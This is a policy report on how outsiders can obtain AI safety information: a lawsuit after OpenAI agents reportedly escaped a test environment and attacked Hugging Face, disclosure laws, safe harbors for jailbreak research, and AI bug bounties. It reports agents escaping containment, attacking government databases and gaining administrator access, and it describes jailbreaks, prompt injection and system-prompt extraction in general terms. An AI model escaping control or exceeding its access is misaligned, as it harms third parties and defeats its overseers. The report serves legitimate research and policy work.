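On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (a danger or obstruction that affects the community at large) and of violating the Unfair Competition Law.

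The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes behind those claims but not SB 53. The state may still rely on SB 53 in the case, since an unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another law. Bonta's theory is broader than a missed filing. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and kept testing models despite evidence that it couldn't contain them.

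The complaint also made information public. Bonta wrote that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He described attacks on foreign government databases that held health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Most of this is a plaintiff's account that no court has tested. The figure of 80 is stronger evidence because Bonta attributes it to the company, but an evaluator can't judge how serious the incidents were from a count alone.

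Bonta had trouble getting more information, even with powers that no researcher has. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that his office had issued a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had published technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He added that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had found.

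The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered Bonta's newsletter about the case when it was a week old and mentioned no ruling. Bonta wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful. In the Reuters and Associated Press accounts, he doesn't ask for the company's internal records to be published.

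Researchers may still learn something if the case continues. California courts presume that documents supporting a decision on the merits are public, and an outsider can ask a judge to unseal them. This presumption doesn't cover material that the two sides only exchange in discovery. A settlement could release more. When US states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, the companies had to make millions of pages of internal documents public, and researchers have used them ever since. That release depended on what the states chose to demand. An outsider who relies on an attorney general pays nothing for the lawsuit but has no say in which records the state seeks or whether it settles for money alone.

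### Citizen suits over chemical records

Congress gave outsiders a more direct way to enforce disclosure in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Congress passed the law after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store and the toxic chemicals they release, and the public can read most of what they report.

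Anyone can sue a company that fails to file certain forms. Lawyers call this a citizen suit because a private person enforces a public duty. The plaintiff must first notify the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait 60 days. If the EPA is already pursuing the violation diligently, the private suit can't go ahead. Otherwise a judge can order the company to file the forms and can also impose penalties, which go to the US Treasury.

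The judge may also award the winner "costs of litigation (including reasonable attorney and expert witness fees)". The mention of expert witnesses matters because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a civil rights case, that a law providing only for attorney's fees didn't cover what a winner had paid its experts. Technical experts could be one of the largest expenses in a dispute over AI evaluations.

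A company can defeat such a lawsuit by filing its overdue forms before the suit begins. In 1995, the nonprofit Citizens for a Better Environment notified a Chicago steel company that it had missed its filings since 1988. The company filed the forms before the 60-day notice period ended. The EPA chose not to sue, but the nonprofit did. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the nonprofit lacked standing, which is the right to bring a claim in federal court. A plaintiff needs an injury that the court can remedy, but the forms were already public, any penalties would go to the Treasury, and the nonprofit couldn't gain standing by suing to recover the cost of the lawsuit itself.

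The nonprofit had therefore obtained seven years of missing records and had to pay for the work itself. It would have had a better case if the company had still been withholding the forms when it sued. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, accepted that a claim for the expense of finding the missing information would have given the nonprofit standing, but that claim failed because the statute covered only the costs of litigation. Congress could have avoided this part of the problem by letting plaintiffs recover the expense of finding the information too.

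### South Africa's right to private records

South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 lets people request any record a private body holds. Under section 50, a company must provide the record if it is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights", the requester follows the procedure, and no ground for refusal applies. The requester doesn't have to prove a violation first.

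South African courts interpret "required" to mean that the requester must show a substantial advantage or some element of need, though the record need not be indispensable. Curiosity about a model probably wouldn't meet that test. A group representing people whose benefits an AI system had wrongly cut off would have a much better argument, because it could point to the right it wanted to protect.

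A nonprofit has used the law to get technical records from a company. The Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance asked the steelmaker ArcelorMittal for its environmental master plan and records about a waste site. ArcelorMittal objected that the group was trying to act as a parallel regulator. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered the company to hand over the documents, relying on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and laws that encourage the public to help protect it. An AI researcher would have fewer such laws to cite.

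Companies can refuse to release trade secrets and information whose release would harm their commercial interests. But they can't use the commercial ground to withhold product test results that would reveal a serious public safety risk. Another clause overrides most refusals if the record would show a substantial breach of the law or an imminent and serious risk to public safety, and the public interest in releasing it clearly outweighs the harm. An evaluation that found a dangerous ability in a released model could fall under either rule.

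The main weaknesses are legal costs and the difficulty of enforcing an order abroad. South African courts usually order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, which can reimburse a successful requester but may financially ruin an unsuccessful one. A requester who wins could still find it hard to enforce the order against a developer whose staff and servers are in California.

### What a fee-award law for AI would need

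An AI disclosure law should start with a duty that a judge can check without deciding whether a model is safe. Citizen suits work well for the chemical forms because a form is either on file or missing. Parts of SB 53 are also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a developer published a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a model, or described the role of outside evaluators. Deciding whether the developer managed its risks well is much harder, and private plaintiffs would need long, expensive trials to prove that it didn't.

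The law must also say who can sue. Federal courts may turn away people who can't show that the missing information harmed them, even if Congress gave everyone the right to sue. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, so California could let any resident sue in its own courts. A procedure for requesting information would also help, because an outsider who asks for a specific document the law entitles them to, and is refused, can show a clearer injury than someone who objects to secrecy in general.

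A notice period would give developers a chance to publish without a lawsuit. Sixty days is reasonable for a missing annual document but too long for a summary due before a model's release, because the model would already be released by the time anyone could sue. Ten days would suit those summaries better.

The fee clause would have to cover plaintiffs who succeed without a judgment. Otherwise, after *Buckhannon* and *Steel Co.*, a developer could publish the information at the last moment and leave the outsider to pay the legal costs. The clause should expressly cover expert fees, the cost of preparing a successful notice, and the reasonable expense of finding information that the developer should have published. It should also require an award to a successful plaintiff, as California's records law does, to avoid years of argument over whether the developer had a respectable excuse.

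As a rough illustration of the effect, suppose the nonprofit in the invented case seeks a document that an AI law requires the developer to publish. A notice costs $10,000, and the developer publishes within the notice period 60% of the time. Otherwise the nonprofit spends another $80,000 on a lawsuit, which it wins 75% of the time because the duty is clear. Whenever it succeeds, it recovers 80% of what it spent.

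| | FOIA lawsuit | AI disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 90% |
| Expected spending | $90,000 | $42,000 |
| Expected recovery | $25,200 | $26,400 |
| **Expected net cost** | **$64,800** | **$15,600** |

The expected recovery barely changes. The net cost falls because the developer often publishes after a letter, so the nonprofit seldom needs to sue. If the law didn't pay for successful notices, the net cost would rise only to $20,400. These results depend on invented odds, but they suggest that drafters should put more effort into writing a clear duty than a generous fee formula. The fee clause still matters because a developer can ignore a letter from someone who can't afford to sue.

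#### Dangerous details

Some safety records would help an attacker, so the law would need a way to separate them from the rest. The chemicals law lets a company withhold a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret, but the company has to name the chemical's general class and justify the claim to the EPA. Anyone can ask the agency to review the claim, and a company that makes a frivolous claim can be fined. Doctors can get the identity under a confidentiality agreement when they need it to treat a patient.

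A similar rule for AI would let a developer withhold the prompts that defeated a safeguard, but not the fact that testers defeated it or how often. A judge could read the full record in private with help from an independent expert. Qualified evaluators could see more of it under a nondisclosure agreement.

Critics could reply that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. In 1999, Congress restricted access to chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios because terrorists might use them. People could still read a limited number of the scenarios in federal reading rooms, without making copies. Reading rooms for AI developers' records wouldn't eliminate leaks. A few records, such as working instructions for a biological attack, would be too dangerous to show to any outsider, but that doesn't justify withholding every incident report.

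#### Nuisance suits

Fee awards can also attract lawyers who care more about settlements than disclosure. California's Proposition 65, a law on chemical warnings, lets private plaintiffs sue after 60 days' notice and keep a quarter of any penalty. These plaintiffs send businesses thousands of notices a year, and most of the settlement money goes to lawyers' fees. Many small companies settle because defending themselves would cost more.

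An AI law limited to large developers would expose far fewer companies to lawsuits, and those companies could afford to defend themselves. The law could also deny plaintiffs a share of penalties, require a qualified evaluator to certify each notice, and make plaintiffs pay for clearly frivolous claims. Competitors might still use it to burden a rival or learn its methods. Denying competitors attorney's fees would discourage some of this, though a large company might be willing to pay its own lawyers.

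A more difficult objection is that developers would write less down. If a candid risk assessment can end up in court, lawyers will advise employees to keep their doubts out of it. Requiring developers to report certain test results, even unflattering ones, would help, but staff could still move frank discussions to phone calls. The law should therefore cover finished assessments and incident reports, not drafts and internal messages, even though outsiders would then miss some warnings that managers overruled.

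Existing state measures don't combine a public duty to disclose safety information with a private lawsuit and a fee award. SB 53 has the duties but no private right to enforce them. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), as introduced in February, lists civil penalties and a new exemption from the state's records law, but no citizen suit. The closest bill, New York's S8331, concerns a different kind of information. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, it would make developers disclose which news content they used for training and let journalism providers sue for damages or a court order. California could come close to this combination by amending SB 53 to let outsiders sue over missing documents, and by replacing the blanket exemption for incident reports with its own rule on redactions.

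## What protects researchers who test a model without the developer's permission?

Researchers who test a released model without permission have few guaranteed protections. Anyone can open an account and send prompts, but developers' terms generally forbid trying to get past a model's safeguards. A developer can sue anyone who tries or close their account. Two federal laws written for other purposes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, could add heavier penalties, though recent rulings make both less threatening than many researchers had feared. The most likely penalty is an account ban, which a developer can impose without going to court.

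### Account suspension

In March 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' flaws, according to an article by AI researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. The companies often explained little about how they enforced these terms and had no formal appeal process. An account ban can also interrupt researchers' unrelated studies, because they use the same accounts for them.

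The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* describes two research projects affected by account bans or suspensions. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, twice banned Reid Southen while he was investigating whether the generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. In the other project, researchers tested several chatbots with jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model produce something it should refuse. Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts on its Ernie chatbot, so the researchers ran only a small experiment on it.

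Both projects still led to publications, so the damage is easy to underestimate. In the invented case, a developer might ban the nonprofit halfway through its $30,000 of model usage. The nonprofit would then have spent $15,000 on results that it could no longer check if the developer disputed them.

A developer could also sue for breach of contract. It would have trouble proving much financial loss from a few thousand prompts the researcher had paid for, but a small nonprofit might give in anyway to avoid legal fees.

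### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company can usually sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. For years, courts disagreed about whether violating a website's terms also violated this law.

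The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. His department's rules prohibited this, but his login gave him access to the database. The Court ruled that he had not violated the act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to reach. By this reasoning, a paying user who sends a forbidden prompt to a chatbot is probably not hacking it. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

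Researchers take a greater risk if they continue after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had collected data from Facebook with users' permission. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but the company switched addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter, though breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough. A researcher who opens a new account after receiving such a letter could face the same argument.

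Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability", take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. It excludes anyone who looks for flaws to extort money from a system's owners.

Tricking an AI agent into leaking a user's email would easily fit that definition, but testing whether a model gives worse medical advice to women might not, because bias is not obviously a security flaw. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can withdraw it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported in its analysis of the copyright decision that the department was considering protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

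### Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Section 1201 prohibits people from bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is also copyrighted, so researchers worried that the section covered AI safeguards. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every jailbreak prompt as a separate act, a study with 10,000 prompts could cost its authors $2 million to $25 million.

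Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary copyright exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption, which originally required them to obey every other law, including the CFAA. The office dropped that condition in 2021, as the security company Rapid7 (2021) reported. Researchers who break another law may still face penalties under it, but they no longer lose the exemption for doing so.

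#### What AI researchers asked for in 2024

The request for an exemption began with a petition to allow research into bias in generative AI models. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, wanted to extend it to "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination, copyright infringement and toxic content. The council's summary of a meeting with the Copyright Office, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), stressed that the exemption should not be limited to security or safety. The Justice Department's computer-crime section also supported an exemption. Groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the stated purposes were too broad to set any limit.

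Register Shira Perlmutter recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian followed her advice in October 2024. Perlmutter considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law, but she concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. She examined three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A password system does control access, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But researchers who open a new account after a ban are using valid credentials, and most trial courts have held that this is not circumvention.
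- **Rate limits.** These make users wait between prompts, but don't require them to supply a key or password. Researchers who slow down their requests are complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training don't lock anything either, since countless prompts get through. A system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

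Perlmutter's other reason was that an exemption would not stop a developer from banning researchers from its servers. The U.S. Copyright Office also found no example of a project abandoned because of section 1201. It wanted evidence more concrete than a general fear of liability, though it didn't require lawsuits or threatening letters. That standard is hard to meet because researchers who decide against a study rarely leave a record of the decision. Perlmutter also feared that an exemption would imply that ordinary testing was illegal without one.

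The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one technique. It thought researchers might violate section 1201 by using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation, so it supported an exemption. NTIA also suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover some AI research, but Perlmutter declined. The security exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of whoever runs the system, so it wouldn't have helped people who test a hosted model without permission.

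#### What the refusal changed

The refusal left researchers better off than before. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which worked with the Hacking Policy Council on the request, argues that researchers can now cite the Copyright Office's reasoning if a developer threatens them under section 1201. But courts don't have to accept that reasoning, and it covers only the techniques the office examined. The center warns that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal. That would include decrypting a model stored on a phone to test it for bias.

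Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address the problem, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. NTIA also doubted that the Copyright Office had the authority to fix all of section 1201's shortcomings.

The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering the next round of exemptions. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and supporters can reply until March 22. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition and will get a full review. Renewed exemptions will last from October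 2027 to October 2030.

Anyone seeking an AI exemption in this round should try to fill the gap in the 2024 evidence. A signed statement from a researcher who dropped a specific study on a lawyer's advice about section 1201 would be more persuasive than another survey of general worries.

### The proposed safe harbor

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research. The second, a technical safe harbor, protects researchers' accounts from bans. The group thought both were necessary because a developer that promises not to sue can still ban a researcher.

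| | Legal safe harbor | Technical safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer promises not to | Sue under the CFAA, section 1201 or similar rules | Suspend researchers' accounts or block their work |
| Research covered | Any flaw, including any output that the terms prohibit | The same |
| When someone judges good faith | After the research, in court if necessary | Before the research, or after a disputed suspension |
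| Who judges it | Ultimately a judge | Preferably an independent reviewer |

Any researcher, including a student without a university's backing, could qualify for protection by obeying the law, protecting users' privacy, avoiding harm to users or disruption to the service, and following the developer's policy for reporting flaws. The protection would not legalize research that was already illegal.

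The legal promise works best if someone judges good faith after the research, because lawsuits are slow and by then there are records of what the researcher did and whether they reported the flaw. It also matters who makes this judgment. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, according to the Knight Institute article on the proposal. A promise on those terms gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

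A safe harbor's protection also depends on how strictly researchers must follow its rules. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, describes a disclosure guide from five government agencies that includes a sample safe harbor requiring only a "good-faith effort to comply". Unlike a rule that demanded full compliance, that wording would protect a researcher who made an honest mistake, such as reporting a flaw a day late.

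Judging good faith in time to prevent a ban is harder, because a developer may have to react to a suspicious account within minutes. Researchers could apply for approval beforehand, but a program that is slow or favors well-known institutions would exclude many of the people the proposal is meant to help. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. This would let more people start work, though a study could still lose several weeks. A developer could offer both, with advance approval for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons and quick appeals for everything else.

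Governments could also make the protection mandatory. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, asked Congress to add AI to a proposed safe harbor for people who study social media. They reported that several companies had said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. But a law can define researchers too narrowly. According to *Policy Pulse*, a defense in Britain's planned reform of its computer-misuse law would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers.

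### Developers' policies since 2024

The 2024 proposal's comparison of company policies is now mainly of historical interest. At the time, several companies protected people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as ways into another user's account, but not people who studied harmful outputs. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promises. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal.

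Later policies mostly continued to require permission:

- **OpenAI.** Its usage policies of January 2025 prohibited users from circumventing safeguards, with exceptions for testing that the company supported and research that followed its publication rules.
- **Anthropic.** Its usage policy of September 2025 prohibited jailbreaking a model to get harmful outputs without prior authorization.
- **Google.** Its policy of December 2024 prohibited getting around safety filters, but said that the company might make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes.
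- **xAI.** Its policy of January 2025 reserved such testing for its official red team and people with the company's approval.
- **Meta.** Researchers can download some of its models and test them on their own computers, where Meta can't suspend them. This doesn't help with models that Meta offers only as a service.

OpenAI's exception was the most useful of these for an independent researcher, because it allowed some research without individual approval. Google's wording let the company decide afterwards whether the work deserved an exception. Developers revise their terms often, so researchers should save a dated copy before they begin.

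HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, and set aside conflicting terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over the same work. This is close to what Longpre and his co-authors wanted, and a shared text saves researchers from comparing each company's wording. But it protects only people who test the systems of companies that have adopted it, and it can't bind a separate company whose product contains the model.

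### Money for a legal defense

Even a researcher with a strong case needs a lawyer. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit that began in 2023 with seed money from Google, helps pay for lawyers for people who face legal trouble over good-faith security research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also advises researchers and sometimes represents them for free. Unlike a fee award, this help is available during a case. But a defense fund for security research might turn down someone who had tested a model for bias, so a fund for AI researchers would need a broader purpose. It would also need enough donors that it could support a researcher even if one of them was suing that researcher.

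Some researchers sued by a developer could recover attorney fees from it under anti-SLAPP laws. Most US states have these laws, which discourage "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or suits meant to silence critics. Under California's law, someone sued over their speech on a public issue can ask the judge to strike the claim. The developer then has to show that its claim has at least minimal merit, usually before the two sides exchange evidence. If it can't, the court must order it to pay the defendant's attorney fees for the motion.

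This rule favors researchers much more than FOIA's does, because the judge can't refuse fees on the grounds that the losing side had a reasonable argument. *Ketchum v. Moses*, which allows California judges to increase a fee award to reflect the lawyers' risk, was itself an anti-SLAPP case. A lawyer might therefore agree to defend a researcher who can't pay.

#### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

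In 2023, X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the network. The nonprofit had collected posts with automated software, which X's terms prohibited, and had used another organization's login to a tool for analyzing social media. X Corp. claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars as advertisers left.

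Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its speech, and used California's anti-SLAPP law to strike the state-law claims, including breach of contract. He dismissed the CFAA claim because X hadn't described the kind of technological harm that *Van Buren* requires, such as damaged data. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If X wins on the state-law claims, the nonprofit will lose its right to recover legal fees for defeating them at this stage.

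The case is a good precedent for AI evaluators, who also collect evidence in ways that a company's terms forbid and then publish criticism. But X made the judge's decision easier by demanding compensation for the effects of the reports. A lawsuit only for the cost of the computing used in prohibited tests would look less like an attack on speech. It would also recover very little, so the developer's main reason for suing would be to discourage other evaluators.

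California's law also doesn't apply to federal claims, so a researcher who defeats a CFAA claim can't use the law to recover the cost of defending against that claim. The CFAA has no fee clause for successful defendants, but copyright law lets a court award fees to whichever side wins a Section 1201 claim.

Where the company sues can matter as much as the merits, and a researcher can't count on being sued in California. X also sued Media Matters, another nonprofit critic, in a federal court in Texas, where the regional appeals court has ruled that the state's anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply in federal cases. Media Matters laid off staff the following year, and its president blamed legal attacks from several sources.

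### Would attackers claim the same protection?

The main objection to a safe harbor is that criminals could pose as researchers, but a promise not to sue would help them very little. Someone who steals data or builds a weapon has broken laws that the promise doesn't affect, and attackers who hide their identity have little interest in a defense that requires them to report what they found. A company could also still sue anyone who didn't meet the safe harbor's conditions.

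Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is riskier because an attacker and a researcher may send the same prompts, and the developer can't see which of them intends to misuse the answers. If the developer had to leave both accounts open until someone had investigated, the attacker could get what they wanted in the meantime.

Safety testing can create additional risk. An amateur could copy a jailbreak prompt from a paper, and it may work on several models before developers can block it. Klyman and colleagues argue that testing adds no risk because hostile governments will look for the same flaws anyway, but that reasoning applies only to attackers who can find the flaws without help, as governments with skilled hackers may. The argument is more convincing for tests of bias or bad medical advice, where a working prompt is of little use to an attacker. For the most dangerous subjects,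 it is reasonable for developers to check who the researchers are, limit what they can do, and delay publication until there is a fix, but the risk in those few subjects doesn't justify banning people who study others.

Perlmutter also raised the concern that researchers who use a developer's servers without permission consume computing power, and that heavy use could make it harder for the company to offer free or cheap access. A safe harbor could deal with this by protecting what researchers ask the model while still requiring them to pay the normal price and respect rate limits.

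### What testing can't reveal

A safe harbor gives researchers permission to test a model, but no right to see the developer's internal documents. If the developer in the invented case adopted one, the nonprofit could try to reproduce the fault without fear of a ban. The nonprofit still couldn't get the incident report, which might include the cause of the fault, the number of people affected and when managers learned of it.

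This limits what the nonprofit could conclude. Reproducing the fault would show that the problem persisted. But if the nonprofit couldn't reproduce it, the developer might have fixed the model, added a filter that hides the fault, or replaced the version involved in the incident. To find out which, the nonprofit would need the developer's records or access to the older version, and a promise not to punish testing doesn't include either.

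## Do bounties and whistleblower awards bring out safety information?

Bounties and whistleblower awards bring out safety information, but most of it goes to developers and regulators, not the public. Developers pay bounties to outside researchers who find flaws in their products. Governments pay whistleblower awards to people, usually insiders, whose evidence leads to a penalty. An insider could hand over the incident report that the nonprofit in the invented case wants, whereas a bounty pays only for what testing can reveal. But neither California's SB 53 nor the pending federal bill on AI whistleblowers offers insiders an award.

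### What a bounty pays for

A bounty is a contract in which the developer sets which kinds of flaw it will pay for, what proof it requires, how much it will pay, what the researcher may publish, and who decides whether a report qualifies.

Software companies have long offered bounties for security bugs, such as a flaw that lets an attacker take over someone else's account. Engineers can usually reproduce a bug like this and tell when they have fixed it. Harmful behavior by a model is harder to verify. The same prompt may get dangerous instructions on one attempt and a refusal on the next. According to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said at a 2024 workshop that the probabilistic nature of AI systems makes it difficult to identify a harm precisely or trace its cause.

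OpenAI pays far more for security bugs than for most safety problems. An exceptional security bug can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The company's Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI (2026) opened that program in March for risks that don't count as security flaws. It mainly covers AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and excludes jailbreaks.

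OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks through private programs that focus on biological threats. Both want a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for one to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* describes Google's program, which pays for reports of data theft and of harmful actions by its AI products, but not for jailbreaks.

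| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Bio Bounty | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Google AI bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, evasion of account controls | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Harmful actions by AI products, data theft, model theft |
| Proof | A hijacking must work at least half the time | The model answers a fixed set of questions | The model gives detailed answers to a confidential set of questions | Severity, novelty and report quality affect the reward |
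| Top price | $7,500 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Confidentiality | No terms in the announcement | Nondisclosure agreement | Nondisclosure agreement, even for fixed flaws | Researchers give Google reasonable notice before publishing |
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, at its sole discretion | A Google panel |

The biology programs set a difficult test. In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. Only the first researcher to succeed could claim the full $25,000.

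*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes all three companies' programs as too narrow. It argues that bounties should produce evidence serious enough to justify halting a model's release. One advantage of a narrow scope is that researchers know in advance what will earn money. But someone who discovers that a model gives women worse medical advice, or behaves better when it detects a test, can't count on payment from any of these programs. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them.

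### What completed programs found

Anthropic has published results from two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask a model and what it answers. In the earlier test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. Those filters also refused many harmless questions and were expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version.

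Participants broke the lighter version in less than a week. From February 3 to 10, 2025, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration model that used it, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000. Some had found a universal or nearly universal jailbreak, and others had used several different jailbreaks.

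The payments averaged about $162 per participant, though most people received nothing. If they each worked about 16 hours, as people did in the earlier test, they earned around $10 an hour on average. This is a good deal for the developer, which pays only for success, but an evaluator couldn't cover its staff costs this way. Even OpenAI's $50,000 would cover only a third of the nonprofit's $150,000 investigation. Anthropic's current program does lower researchers' costs by giving them free use of a model for testing.

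#### What the public learns

The public learned from the February challenge that determined testers could defeat the filters within days, because Anthropic chose to publish the result. Under its current program, Anthropic can publish whatever researchers submit, but researchers may reveal only that the program exists and that they took part. They need the company's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even a fixed one, or to describe the model and safeguards they tested.

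Secrecy is reasonable for a method that still gets biological weapons advice out of a model, but much harder to justify once the method no longer works. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for security flaws in many companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI developers could set a similar deadline, after which researchers could describe the failure but not the exact prompt, which might still work on another company's model.

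Publishing the number of participants, hours and successful attempts would also make an unclaimed bounty informative. If 300 skilled people tried for a month to win $50,000 and failed, customers would have good reason to trust the safeguard. Without these figures, they can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or few people tried to break it. Changes in the maximum reward are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's was $15,000 in 2024. It rose to $25,000 the following year, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and is now $35,000. The increases might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the company considers them more dangerous, or that it wanted more applicants.

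A researcher who wants to publish freely can test the model outside the bounty program but gives up the payment. The researcher also risks an account ban unless the developer has adopted a safe harbor.

#### Weak reports and rare failures

Paying for each finding encourages people to submit many trivial or mistaken ones. The open-source data-transfer project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Each bad report takes time that could be spent fixing a real flaw. OpenAI now adds a 15% bonus to its security bounties when a report includes a reproducible demonstration.

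Strict proof requirements deter weak reports but can exclude serious problems. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that takes over a user's agent. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers these attacks only if they work at least half the time, but an attack that works one time in ten could still hijack 100 agents out of 1,000. A better rule would pay smaller bounties for rarer failures, with researchers measuring the failure rate over a fixed number of attempts.

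### Whistleblower awards

The best-known whistleblower awards come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. If someone voluntarily provides original information that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Several people may have to share that amount.

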